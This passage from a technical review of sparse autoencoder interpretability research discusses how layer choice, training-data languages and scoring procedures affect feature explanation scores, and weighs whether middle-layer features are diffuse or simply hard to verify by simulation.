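A fair comparison between layers requires dictionaries of the same size at every layer, trained on the same text. Several other suites now provide them. *Llama Scope* (2024) covers Llama 3.1 8B, *Qwen-Scope* covers seven Qwen models, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers five sizes of Gemma 3. The largest dictionaries in *Gemma Scope 2* again cover only certain layers, but these are spread out, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth.

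Comparisons across all layers, such as those by Karne and in *Qwen-Scope*, still mostly find that languages share the most features around the middle, so the tendency to train autoencoders on middle layers can't explain that peak.

There is less evidence on whether features are also most abstract in the middle. The GPT-2 small comparison by Gao and colleagues suggests that features depend less on surface patterns in later layers, but it doesn't show a peak halfway through. This supports OpenAI's choice of a later layer at least as well as Anthropic's choice of a middle one.

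The most widely shared features are also not always the most useful. *Qwen-Scope* also built a simple toxicity detector that flags a text if any of a few selected features fires on it. In both models tested, the best layer gave an F1 score above 0.90 on English text. F1 is high only when the detector catches most toxic texts and raises few false alarms. The strongest results came from a narrow band of middle-to-late layers, whereas the overlap between languages was highest in the middle.

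Counting features layer by layer can also count the same concept more than once, because the residual stream carries information forward and SAEs at several layers may each learn a feature for that concept. McDougall and colleagues ran into such duplicates when they tried to combine dictionaries from different layers, and they list matching features across layers as an open problem. Finding a bridge feature at layer 17 therefore doesn't show that the model first represents bridges there.

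### Choosing a layer by a rule

Researchers often choose a layer for steering (changing activations to influence the output) by trying many layers and keeping the best. Schut and colleagues tested every fifth layer when steering the topic of a text and every second layer when steering its language, then reported results for the best layers. On average, steering worked in 20–40% of layers.

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) proposes a rule that can select layers for language steering before anyone trains an SAE. At each layer, it calculates a vector for each language by taking the average activation on that language's tokens and subtracting the average on all other languages. It then computes the correlation between every pair of these vectors. With $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_N$ for the eigenvalues of the resulting table of correlations for $N$ languages,

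$$f_\ell = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_N}, \qquad s_\ell = 1 - f_\ell$$

Each eigenvalue measures how much of the variation among the language vectors lies along one direction. The score $f_\ell$, which the paper calls multilinguality, is the share along the direction with the largest eigenvalue. The remainder, $s_\ell$, is separability, or how distinct the languages remain. The rule selects layers where the two scores are equal. With the 21 languages in the study, the eigenvalues add up to 21, so the scores are equal when the largest eigenvalue is 10.5.

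The two curves cross near layers 14 and 23 of the 42 in Gemma 2 9B and around layers 13 to 15 of the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, all in the central third. When the researchers steered the model towards a language other than the prompt's, these layers gave the best overall balance between producing the intended language and preserving the meaning. Steering towards the prompt's own language improved with depth in Llama but worked better in earlier layers in Gemma.

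This is better evidence for the middle layers than an expectation alone, because the rule's prediction could have failed. But the rule's two scores give the same information, since each is 1 minus the other, and the paper acknowledges that the 0.5 threshold is a working definition. A high $f_\ell$ also doesn't necessarily mean that languages share something. If half of the language vectors pointed one way and the other half pointed the opposite way, $f_\ell$ would reach its maximum of 1, even though the direction separated two groups of languages.

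The rule also selects for layers that balance shared and language-specific information, which is useful for changing the output language. Someone looking for the most abstract features might need a different layer. With only two models tested, it is too early to treat the rule as general.

*Qwen-Scope* uses a more direct shortcut to choose a layer for its toxicity detector. For each feature, it subtracts the share of clean texts that activate it from the share of toxic texts that do, then picks the layer containing the feature with the largest difference. That layer was usually the best one or close to it. Unlike the language rule, this method needs a trained SAE at every layer, but it works for any property that has labelled examples.

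### The languages in the training text

An SAE can only learn dedicated features for patterns that appear in its training data. To test how much this matters, *Multilingual Steering by Design* compared SAEs trained on English Wikipedia with SAEs trained on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in 21 languages. Each SAE had the same design and about 123 million training tokens. The multilingual SAEs were better for steering Gemma 2 9B on every reported measure. The gains in Llama 3.1 8B were smaller.

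The same study applied its layer rule to the features of existing sparse autoencoder suites. For Gemma Scope, the rule selected layers 14 and 23, the same layers as for the raw activations. For Llama Scope, the curves never clearly crossed. At every layer, Llama Scope's features separated the languages less well than the residual stream they came from, and steering with them had almost no benefit.

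The paper attributes this to Llama Scope's English-heavy training data and to its design, without separating their effects. The languages looked more alike in the SAE's features than in the model's own activations, which supports the earlier suspicion that some apparent sharing comes from the SAE rather than the model. This problem can occur at any layer.

The languages in an SAE suite's training data can be hard to check. According to *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope all used proprietary text. The paper's own SAEs, for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, are easier to reproduce because they use the open FineWeb-Edu collection, but its text is in English.

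The Tiny Aya SAEs were trained on balanced text in 61 languages, but the dataset lacked six African languages that the model supports, including Hausa, Igbo and Zulu. Cohere Labs therefore advises against firm conclusions about the model variant for Africa and West Asia. An SAE may still respond to input unlike its training data, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature did with pictures, but only if the model represents that input with directions the SAE has learned.

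### When the middle is the wrong choice

Researchers need to look at early layers to study how a model handles words split into pieces. In the 12-layer models of Harrasse and colleagues, the pieces were mostly put back together by layer 3, so an SAE trained on a middle layer would mainly show the result. If a model gives poor answers in Arabic because it assembles the words badly, a middle-layer SAE might show that the right concept is missing but not why.

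Researchers studying how a model chooses its words usually need to look at later layers. A middle-layer feature for "large" may help the model produce "grand" in French, but features that favour the French word over the English one often appear later. The reputation feature that Paulo and colleagues could describe only by its output was also in a late layer.

Tracing a complete computation requires looking at more than one layer. A middle-layer SAE can show that a model represents an opposite, but not how it recognised the request for one or how it turned the answer into a Chinese word. Lindsey and colleagues could follow those steps because their cross-layer transcoder covered every layer.

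## Whether middle-layer features really score lower

In the studies that compare layers, explanation scores for neurons fall from the early layers to the late ones. Scores for SAE features also fall with depth in small models, but in larger models they seem to stay about level after the first few layers. The studies don't show a dip in the middle layers, which we would expect if those layers held the most abstract features and abstract features were hard to explain.

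Middle-layer features get moderate scores, but so do features in other layers, and the scores depend mainly on the test. In Gemma 2 9B, the median scores for fuzzing and detection are 0.76 and 0.74, about halfway between guessing and a perfect score. The median simulation score is only about 0.3.

### Neurons

Early evidence that deeper layers are harder to explain came from Bills and colleagues' work on the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht describe the simulation scores from that work as generally low, and lower still in deeper layers. Bills and colleagues were more cautious in their announcement, saying that their method worked poorly on larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain.

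Neurons in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL had an average simulation score of 0.147 on a mix of strongly activating and random passages. Layer 10 comes before the middle layers, since the model has 48 layers and its central third starts at about layer 16. If scores keep falling with depth, neurons in the middle layers average less than 0.147.

Layer 10 also contains directions that are much easier to describe than its neurons. Bills and colleagues started with random directions, had GPT-4 describe what activated each one, and adjusted the direction to match the activations simulated from that description. After they repeated these steps, the directions scored 0.718 on average. The high average is not surprising, because they had optimised the directions for this score. But it shows that GPT-4 can describe at least some of what layer 10 represents, and that the low scores come partly from using neurons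 as the units.

Neurons also score poorly on easier tests. When Paulo and colleagues considered only the 32 most active neurons at each token, the median scores in Gemma 2 9B were 0.62 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection. In Llama 3.1 8B they were 0.55 and 0.53, barely above chance.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a similar result for 100 random neurons in a small conventional model. The scorer, given a description and 20 passages, half of which activated the neuron, was right 56.5% of the time. In a wider model that allows only a few neurons to be active at once, accuracy was 86.6%. A conventional model of the same width reached 66.7%, so most of the improvement came from having fewer active neurons.

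These comparisons don't separate the layers, so they can't confirm the decline in GPT-2 XL. They do show that neuron scores are a poor guide to feature scores, so features need their own comparison across layers.

### Simulation scores for features

Cunningham and colleagues compared the simulation scores of SAE features in the six layers of Pythia-70M with those of several alternatives. The best alternative was independent component analysis, an older method that looks for directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible. SAE features scored clearly higher in the early layers, about the same as independent component analysis in layer 4, and hardly better than the alternatives in the final layer.

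The advantage of SAE features can shrink without the features becoming harder to explain. If they scored 0.35 in every layer while the alternative rose from 0.15 to 0.35, the advantage would disappear. The advantage was also smallest in layers 4 and 5, the last third of the model, rather than in the middle. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well in later layers, or that later features may be more complex or easier to describe by their effects.

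*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) studied features from an early, a middle and a late layer of Gemma 2 9B (9, 20 and 31 of 42). Google's Gemini Flash described 1,000 features from each of 154 dictionaries and simulated their activations, and five people judged another 405 features. The study compared three SAE designs, which scored about the same. Neither it nor *Gemma Scope*, in which Lieberum and colleagues later reused the results, draws a conclusion about depth. Gemini Flash simulated activations on the same passages it had used to write the descriptions, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a description works on new text.

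Other simulation scores for SAE features are averages or medians that don't distinguish between layers. For 100 features of Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues report a median of 0.29 with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer and 0.33 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Descriptions written by people scored only slightly higher, at 0.36. A correlation of 0.29 means the predictions account for about 8% of the variance in the activations ($0.29^2 \approx 0.08$).

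Individual features vary much more than these medians suggest, even within the middle layers. One feature in layer 24 had a simulation score of 0.73. Its description mentions logical operators and conjunctions, and the scorer correctly picked out the word "plus" in several sentences. A feature in layer 16, described as words that connect clauses or indicate movement, scored 0.04 because the scorer chose the wrong words.

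*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) reports similar averages for four other models. Its SAEs, trained on the outputs of feed-forward blocks, had simulation scores of 0.28 to 0.35. The evaluation covered only 50 features in each setting and used only passages that activated the feature, so distinguishing these from passages that didn't could not raise the score.

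They also scored skip transcoders, transcoders with an added linear path from input to output. These had simulation scores of 0.42 to 0.51 on the same models, 0.09 to 0.19 higher than the SAEs. The type of dictionary can therefore change the score a lot for the same language model. A simulation score of about 0.3 seems normal for SAE features under this kind of test, rather than peculiar to the middle layers.

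### Fuzzing and detection scores for features

Paulo and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the middle layers. They scored about 300 features per layer in Gemma 2 9B, from dictionaries of 131,000 features. For both fuzzing and detection, scores were lowest in the earliest layers and roughly constant after the first few.

This comparison could miss a dip of 0.02 in the middle layers, but a dip of 0.1 should be obvious. Half of all detection scores lie between 0.63 and 0.85. If the spread is similar in each layer, the difference between two medians, each based on 300 features, has a margin of error of about 0.03.

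The dictionaries also differ in sparsity, although they are all the same size. On average, 30 features are active per token in the layer 13 dictionary and 56 in the layer 14 dictionary. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of depth, but the scores still stay fairly level.

The low scores in the earliest layers are surprising, because early features often respond to particular words, which should be easy to name. But some descriptions are vague. One layer 0 feature, described as "various nouns denoting sports, social groups, and objects", scored 0.70 on one test and 0.57 on the other. Another feature in the same layer, for adjectives such as "experienced" and "skilled", scored above 0.8 on both.

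Intervention scores, which test descriptions of a feature's effects, follow a different pattern. In Gemma 2 9B they are low in the early layers and higher in later ones, so by this measure, too, the middle layers are not the hardest to explain. Paulo and colleagues think the scores rise because later features are closer to the output.

Smaller models give a different result for fuzzing and detection. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models and scored 100 features from each SAE. Both scores fell with depth in the models with 70 million, 160 million and 410 million parameters, but showed no overall decline in the 1-billion-parameter model.

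| Study | What it scores | Measure | Pattern with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | neurons of GPT-2 XL | simulation | falls |
| Cunningham and colleagues | SAE features of Pythia-70M | simulation | advantage over other methods shrinks |
| Heap and colleagues | SAE features of Pythia 70M, 160M and 410M | fuzzing and detection | falls |
| Heap and colleagues | SAE features of Pythia 1B | fuzzing and detection | no overall fall |
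| Paulo and colleagues | SAE features of Gemma 2 9B | fuzzing and detection | lowest in the first layers, then level |

Atkinson and Feucht summarise an older study by Singh, Hsu and their colleagues, in which scores also fell with depth in BERT, a language model from 2018. Singh, Hsu and their colleagues had another model write text that fitted each dictionary feature's description, then measured how much more strongly the feature responded to this text than to unrelated text. This method doesn't involve predicting activations token by token, so the fall with depth is not limited to simulation scoring. But they based the descriptions on short phrases, which puts features that depend on longer contexts at a disadvantage.

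### Scores from models with random weights

A fall in scores could mean that features become more abstract with depth. Heap and colleagues provide a way to check this, because they also trained SAEs on untrained models, which should have no abstract concepts.

They used several randomised versions of each Pythia model. One was the model before training. In two others, they replaced trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In one of these they replaced all the weights, and in the other they kept the trained vectors for individual tokens. As a control, they kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so the model had no consistent information about which token it was reading.

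The SAEs from the randomised models often scored about as well as those from the trained model. In Pythia 6.9B, the largest model tested, the fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped at the layers examined, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest models.

A random model can score well because the same word starts from the same vector each time, and the residual stream can carry that information through the random layers. In a randomised Pythia 6.9B, one feature in layer 24 of 32 fired on the word "tasks". The explainer said it fired on nouns for tasks, responsibilities or jobs, which is close enough to help a scorer even though the random layers have learned nothing about work.

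Multiplying by random weights can also leave a sparse structure intact. Suppose an input vector $\mathbf{x}$ is a sum of a few active features $\mathbf{z}$, with directions given by a matrix $D$, plus some noise $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$. A random matrix $W$ then gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z} + W\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

The features point in new directions, but still only a few are active at once, so an SAE may be able to find them. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy examples that random networks can make their inputs sparser. They did not determine which effect matters more in language models.

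Trained and randomised models did differ in how many tokens activated each feature. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of a feature's activation over tokens, which is low if most of the activation falls on one token. The entropy rose with depth in trained models, but in randomised models it tended to be lower and did not rise, so their features mostly continued to respond to one or a few words.

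These results affect both patterns in the table. Heap and colleagues describe the fall in scores in the small models as an overall trend, and report that trained and randomised versions perform similarly. Because the fall also occurs in the randomised models, it can't be evidence that features are becoming more abstract.

The flat scores in larger models are just as ambiguous, because features can become less tied to single words while the average score stays the same. A feature that depends on many words is not always hard to explain. In Pythia 6.9B, some features of the trained model had activations spread over many tokens and still scored well on fuzzing, although such features generally scored worse in the randomised versions.

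The scores at least separate trained SAEs from random ones. When Paulo and colleagues applied an SAE with random weights to the trained Gemma 2 9B, its median scores were 0.55 for fuzzing and 0.54 for detection, far below those of the trained SAE. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also found much lower simulation scores for a random SAE at layer 20, though the average was still above zero. A good score is therefore evidence that the SAE has found regular patterns in the activations, but not that the language model learned those patterns.

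### How much the scoring procedure matters

Scores can differ more between procedures than between layers. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose report average simulation scores of 0.28 and 0.30 for SAE features in Pythia-160M, while the averages that van der Ben and colleagues obtained for the same model were all about 0.57 or higher. The two groups used different dictionaries and scoring models. Comparing an early-layer score from one study with a middle-layer score from the other could therefore show a large difference that has nothing to do with depth.

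In a July 2026 study, van der Ben and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores came from SAE design and how much from four choices in the scoring procedure: the source of the text, the random draw of passages, the explainer and the wording of the description. Together, the four choices accounted for more of the variation than SAE design did, for every score and both models tested.

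For simulation on Pythia-160M, which passages were drawn accounted for 59% of the variation, and SAE design for less than 7%. For detection on Apertus-8B, the source of the text accounted for 50% and SAE design for 11%. The tests covered only one layer of each model, so they did not measure how depth compares with these factors, or whether a change in procedure affects all layers equally.

These results are another reason to compare layers only within a single study, and by their average scores rather than their best features. When van der Ben and colleagues drew new passages, the ten features with the best simulation or detection scores overlapped with the top ten from the previous draw no more than chance would predict, or only slightly more.

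Even within one study, Paulo and colleagues obtained a median fuzzing score of 0.77 when they gave the explainer passages from the whole activation range and 0.73 when they gave it only the strongest ones. The descriptions based on the strongest passages worked especially badly where the feature was weakly active. If weak activations are harder to describe in some layers than in others, a test limited to strong activations could miss a difference between those layers.

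The scored features may also be a biased sample. Cunningham and colleagues skipped any feature that was active in fewer than 20 of their 50,000 text fragments. This mattered most for SAEs trained on feed-forward blocks, where many features in the middle and later layers never activated. In some dictionaries, fewer than half the features were active enough to score. The average score for such a layer covers only its more frequently active features, which may be easier or harder to explain than the rest.

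Poor SAE training can produce a decline by itself. Heap and colleagues trained one set of SAEs for Pythia 1B on 1 million tokens instead of 1 billion. The scores were only slightly lower in the earliest layers but fell sharply with depth. Too little training probably doesn't explain the decline in the smaller models, because SAEs for Pythia 70M and 410M gave similar results when trained on 1 billion tokens instead of the 100 million used in the main experiment.

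Dictionary size is also unlikely to explain why small and large models differ. Heap and colleagues gave each dictionary 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, so larger models had larger dictionaries. But when they used a dictionary with only twice as many features as dimensions for Pythia 1B, the scores remained similar. Paulo and colleagues found somewhat higher scores with a larger dictionary in Gemma 2 9B, where the median detection score was 0.70 with 16,000 features and 0.74 with 131,000. Whether scores fall with depth seems to depend more on the size of the language model, though the reason is unclear.

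### How far moderate scores in the middle are a fact

There is no good evidence that SAE features have lower simulation scores in the middle layers than elsewhere. Scores of around 0.3 are common enough to need an explanation, but they occur in several models and are not known to be specific to the middle layers. Chen's result for layer 8 of 12 in GPT-2 small was similar. In Pythia-70M, the advantage over other methods was smallest at the end of the network, and the larger studies report simulation scores without drawing conclusions about depth.

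The best evidence is against a dip in fuzzing and detection scores. Middle-layer features in Gemma 2 9B score about as well as later ones and better than the earliest ones. Any explanation based on the abstractness of middle-layer features must therefore explain why the scores that depend less on exact tokens don't fall there too.

A direct test would score features at every layer of a large model by both simulation and detection, using dictionaries of equal size and sparsity and several samples of passages. Repeating the test on a randomised copy of the model would show how much of any change in scores across layers comes from what the model has learned.

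## The first explanation: the features are diffuse

The moderate scores may be accurate. If a feature has no compact pattern of activation, no short description will fit it well, and any fair test should give it a low score. Such a feature could be called "diffuse", but the word can mean three different things, which affect the scores differently.

### Three meanings of "diffuse"

A feature is *thinly spread* if its activation is low and nearly the same on many tokens. A feature for legal text, for example, might have an activation of 2 or 3 on every word of a contract. The scorer then has little variation to predict, so the simulation score can be low even if the description is right. Scores on detection and the intruder test shouldn't drop, because these tests only require recognising the kind of passage.

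A concept is *split* if representing it takes several features or neurons. One feature might fire on bridges in travel writing and another on bridges in engineering reports. An explainer would probably describe both as "bridges", which is too broad for either. But random passages seldom mention bridges, so the detection score would stay high. In the intruder test, the odd passage would probably be the only one without a bridge. The simulation score would fall only if some test passages mentioned bridges without activating the feature.

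A feature is *polysemantic* if it is active in unrelated contexts, such as recipes and tax law. This lowers all three scores, though not equally. Suppose a description covers a share $c$ of the feature's activations and misses the rest, and the scorer applies it perfectly. In a detection test with equal numbers of activating and silent passages, the scorer recognises a share $c$ of the activating ones and rejects all the silent ones. For simulation, suppose also that the feature is rare and equally strong whenever it is active. Then

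$$\text{detection} = \frac{1+c}{2}, \qquad \text{simulation} \approx \sqrt{c}$$

If the feature has two equally common meanings and the description names one of them, $c$ is 0.5, which gives a detection score of 0.75 and a simulation score of 0.71. The median detection score for Gemma 2 9B is almost exactly 0.75, but the median simulation score is only 0.29, which would require the description to miss 92% of the activations. On this rough model, missing meanings can't explain both medians. Something else must be lowering the simulation scores, such as predictions that fall on the wrong token.

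The same feature would do fairly well on the intruder test. One time in eight, its four activating passages all have the same meaning and the intruder is obvious. Half the time, three passages have one meaning and the fourth has the other, so two passages look out of place and the judge has to guess between them. In the remaining three eighths of cases, two passages have each meaning. A judge who notices the pairs will always find the intruder in these cases, which gives an overall accuracy of $1/8 + 1/4 + 3/8 = 0.75$. A judge who doesn't notice them and guesses among all five passages will have an overall accuracy of 0.45. Accuracy falls to the chance level of 0.2 only for features with many unrelated meanings.

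| Meaning of "diffuse" | Simulation | Detection | Intruder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| thinly spread | can fall to 0 | high | high |
| split | slightly lower | high against random passages | high |
| polysemantic (two meanings, one described) | about 0.7 | about 0.75 | 45–75% |

### A good description with a score of zero

A diffuse feature can score very poorly in simulation even when the predicted activations are close to the real ones. Suppose a feature has the activations 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 on eight tokens, and the scorer predicts 3, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3, 2, 2. The predictions are off by only 0.5 on average. Both lists have a mean of 2.5, so every value lies 0.5 above or below it. Multiplying the paired deviations gives −0.25, 0.25, 0.25, −0.25, repeated once. These products add up to 0, so the correlation is 0.

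The description may be right that the feature is active throughout this kind of text, but the score depends only on small variations in its activation, which could be noise.

If the test also includes an eight-token passage on which the feature is inactive, and the scorer correctly predicts 0 for each token, the correlation rises to $25/27$, or 0.93. Thinly spread activation therefore produces low simulation scores mainly when every test passage activates the feature, or when the feature is active on nearly all text.

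Most features are not diffuse. In the data that Paulo and colleagues collected from Gemma 2 9B, most were active in less than 0.1% of the text. Paulo and Belrose found that many features fire on more than one token in a passage, sometimes on several in a row, but a short run of active tokens still leaves plenty of variation to predict. Chen's results for GPT-2 small also count against diffuseness as a general explanation, because most of the simulation score came from ranking tokens within a passage, and a diffuse feature would vary too little between tokens to give much to rank. The few features that fire on most tokens of a language are better candidates for this explanation.

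### Descriptions at weak activation

A polysemantic feature may have one clear meaning when it is strongly active and others when it is weakly active. An explainer that sees only the passages that activate it most strongly would miss part of what the feature does. In Paulo and colleagues' sampling experiments, two of the features, from layers 8 and 32 of the 42 in Gemma 2 9B, gave opposite results on this question.

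| Feature | Passages shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| buffers (layer 8) | strongest only | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| buffers (layer 8) | whole range | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| food (layer 32) | strongest only | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| food (layer 32) | whole range | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The buffer feature also responds to "buff" and Buffy, so it is polysemantic if we go by meaning. The description that mentions only buffers has a detection score of 0.74, about what the formula above gives for a description that covers half of the activations. Adding the other uses to the description raised the score to 0.93. A polysemantic feature can thus score very well if its meanings can be listed briefly.

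The food feature shows that an incoherent description can come from a coherent feature. The explainer that saw passages from the whole activation range failed to notice the food. The food description had a detection score of 0.89, so the scorer must have recognised at least 78% of the activating passages, even if it rejected every passage in which the feature was inactive. Paulo and colleagues normally test with equal numbers of passages from each tenth of the activation range. If they did so here, the food description must also fit many passages in which the feature is only weakly active.

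Despite these cases, sampling makes little difference on average. The median detection score was 0.72 with the strongest passages and 0.74 with passages from the whole range, and the difference for fuzzing was also small. Most of the gap to a perfect score would therefore remain even with better sampling. Descriptions based on the strongest passages were better at ruling out text where the feature was inactive than those based on the whole range. Even the whole-range descriptions became less accurate where the feature was weakly active.

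That loss of accuracy may occur because the weak activations have other meanings, or because they have the same meaning in a form that is harder to put into words. Neither example comes from the middle layers.

### Finding a pattern without a description

The intruder test doesn't use an explainer, so a low score can't be due to a bad description. In Paulo and Belrose's test on SmolLM2 135M, people found the intruder 65% of the time. This is far above chance and suggests that most of the features have some recognisable pattern. They could still have more than one, because 65% is within the range calculated above for features with two meanings. Each feature had only about 10 to 20 trials, so luck probably accounts for some of the highest scores.

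The test provides little evidence about the middle layers in particular. Paulo and Belrose pooled the results for about 14 features from each of four layers, and only one of those layers, layer 15 of 30, is in the central third. Their SAEs were also applied to the outputs of feed-forward blocks, whereas many of the other scores are for features from the residual stream.

Accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower for the weakest activations than for the strongest, but still well above chance. For the most recognisable features, it stayed above 75% even on the weakest activations, while for the others it fell more steeply. Weak activations therefore carry some information, at least for the most recognisable features.

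In a second version of the test, all five passages activated the feature, but one activated it at a different strength. If a feature has a single meaning and is either on or off, the passages should look alike whatever their activation strength, and the judge should pick the intruder 20% of the time, by chance. When four passages had the strongest activations and the intruder the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features can't be both monosemantic (having only one meaning) and binary.

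A feature could also have a single meaning that comes in degrees, like praise that ranges from polite to ecstatic. In that case, a strong passage among weak ones should be about as easy to find as a weak passage among strong ones. But when most of the passages were weak, Llama almost never did better than chance, and its accuracy fell to about 13% when the intruder was strong. Perhaps strong passages resemble each other while weak ones vary, so a weak passage looks like the intruder. This would fit a feature with a clear central meaning and looser associations.

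A version of the test that takes less compute suggests that the associations aren't completely unrelated. It used an embedding model to compare whole passages. Except for the strongest tenth, passages of different strengths were hard to tell apart. Paulo and Belrose think that the surrounding text is similar at all strengths and only the active tokens differ. The evidence is weak, because the embedding model is small and largely insensitive to which tokens are marked.

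The intruder results also roughly indicate how much diffuseness affects the usual scores. Across the 56 features, human accuracy correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.50 with detection scores. Squaring these gives 0.48 and 0.25, so differences in how recognisable the features were could account for about half of the variation in fuzzing scores and a quarter of the variation in detection scores. Features without a visible pattern score worse, but much of the variation comes from other sources, including the small number of trials.

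### Concepts split over several features or neurons

Researchers can test for splitting by deleting one feature and checking whether the rest of the activation vector still carries the same information. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* did this with features that respond to a single word. After deleting a feature, the researchers decoded the vector at the same layer with the logit lens and checked the word's rank among all tokens. They counted the feature as redundant if this rank was at most about twice what it had been before the deletion.

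With Llama Scope SAEs, 96% to 98% of the features were redundant in this sense, compared with 62% to 71% for Gemma Scope in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. So even the presence of a single word is often represented by more than one feature. The language models differ as well as the SAEs, so the comparison can't show which causes the difference.

Facts also seem to be split among neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so each one can still be interpreted.

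Larger models also use more neurons at a time. Tigges and colleagues deleted the weakest neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks. Removing 92.2% of the activations in those blocks raised loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the increase in loss within the same limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. This doesn't necessarily mean that each concept is split more finely, because a larger model may represent more concepts at each token.

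Splitting is a poor explanation for moderate detection scores, because testing on random passages rarely reveals it. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of descriptions failed to distinguish a feature from others with similar directions. Splitting may therefore inflate the published scores. Larger dictionaries should divide concepts more finely, yet in Gemma 2 9B the larger dictionary had the higher detection score.

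### Neurons with one main job

If neurons have fewer unrelated meanings than researchers thought, the same may be true of features. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Most of the rest have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% of all neurons are not yet understood.

Cammarata argues that much of what looks like polysemanticity comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually starts responding to things related to what it already detects. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would find no connection. The buffer feature in Gemma 2 9B could be similar, since "buffer" and "Buffy" share most of their spelling.

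Automated tools can also wrongly assign a second meaning to a neuron. Because one tool considered only the preceding text, it listed unrelated functions for a neuron that responds to the Titanic. In many of those cases, the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" came next. The neuron also responded weakly to other voyages and steam engines, which are loosely related to the Titanic.

Weak activations may also affect the model less than strong ones. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that descriptions are more precise in those ranges. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote descriptions of it. A judge using these descriptions could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. More careful descriptions can therefore score highly, although random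 text is an easy comparison.

Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Cammarata notes that the share of neurons with one job varies with depth, so even if the essay's estimate is right, it may not hold for the middle layers. Shone and Dunlap found a low rate of unrelated concepts in what neurons add to the residual stream, whereas simulation and detection test what activates them.

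The results may not carry over to SAE features either. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to pack extra concepts into the residual stream but not into the neurons, partly because the residual stream needs compression much more. If so, an SAE could have trouble separating the concepts in the residual stream even if the neurons didn't mix unrelated concepts. Still, the neuron results show that a list of apparently unrelated contexts is weak evidence of polysemanticity, and this matters most for abstract features.

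### One meaning in many contexts

Features tied to a single word are rare in the middle layers of GPT-2 small. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* counted 364 across all 12 layers, 331 of them in layer 0 and only seven in layers 4 to 7. The study's figure of 1.48% is this total divided by the size of one layer's dictionary. The 364 are 0.12% of all 294,912 features.

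In Gemma 2 2B, the study found such features at many depths, including 158 in layer 12 of 26. But it used a different method for this model, which could select at most 1% of the features in any layer, or about 164, so a large concentration in the first layers would not have shown up.

The study calls every feature that isn't tied to one word polysemantic. This label is convenient for comparing the two groups, but it also covers features with a single abstract meaning, such as the features for opposites in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of these features could be active in text about size, temperature or wealth, and in several languages. The passages might share no topic or content words, but the feature would still have the precise meaning that the next word should be an opposite. Lindsey and colleagues swapped antonym features for synonym features, and despite its limits, the experiment suggests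 that the features act as a single operation rather than a collection of unrelated ones.

The more abstract a feature is, the more likely people are to mistake it for a polysemantic one. This is a serious problem for the claim that middle-layer features are diffuse.

The intruder test doesn't fully avoid the problem. The features for opposites were active on an opening quotation mark, so a judge would see four passages with a quotation mark highlighted and one with random words highlighted. The judge could pick out the intruder without noticing that the other four passages all call for an opposite. A fairer version would highlight a quotation mark in the intruder too.

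Someone could make the same defence of a feature that really is polysemantic. The difference is whether the feature's description can be used to predict where else it will fire. If a feature represents oppositeness, it should also fire on a Turkish prompt for the opposite of "early", even if no one has tested it on Turkish or on words about time. A description that merely lists recipes and tax law provides no basis for such a prediction.

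## The second explanation: abstract concepts are hard to verify by simulation

The other explanation is that the test is flawed. To get a high simulation score, a description must let the scorer predict exactly which tokens a feature fires on. According to this argument, an abstract concept is a property of a whole passage rather than of any single word. The scorer could therefore be given a correct description and still fail to predict the tokens, so the score would be low.

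If this explanation is right, simulation should lower the scores of abstract features more than those of concrete ones, and abstract features should do better on tests that don't require predicting which token a feature activates on. There is good evidence that predicting activation on the wrong token lowers simulation scores, but much less evidence that this happens mainly to abstract features.

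### What a misplaced prediction costs

Suppose a feature fires on one token of an eight-token passage, with an activation of 8. The description identifies the four-token phrase containing that token but not the specific word, so the scorer predicts 5 on all four tokens and 0 elsewhere. The mean activation is 1 and the mean prediction is 2.5. The products of the deviations from these means add up to 20, and the squared deviations add up to 56 for the activations and 50 for the predictions, so the correlation is $20/\sqrt{56\times 50}$, or about 0.38. A detection test would count the same passage as correct.

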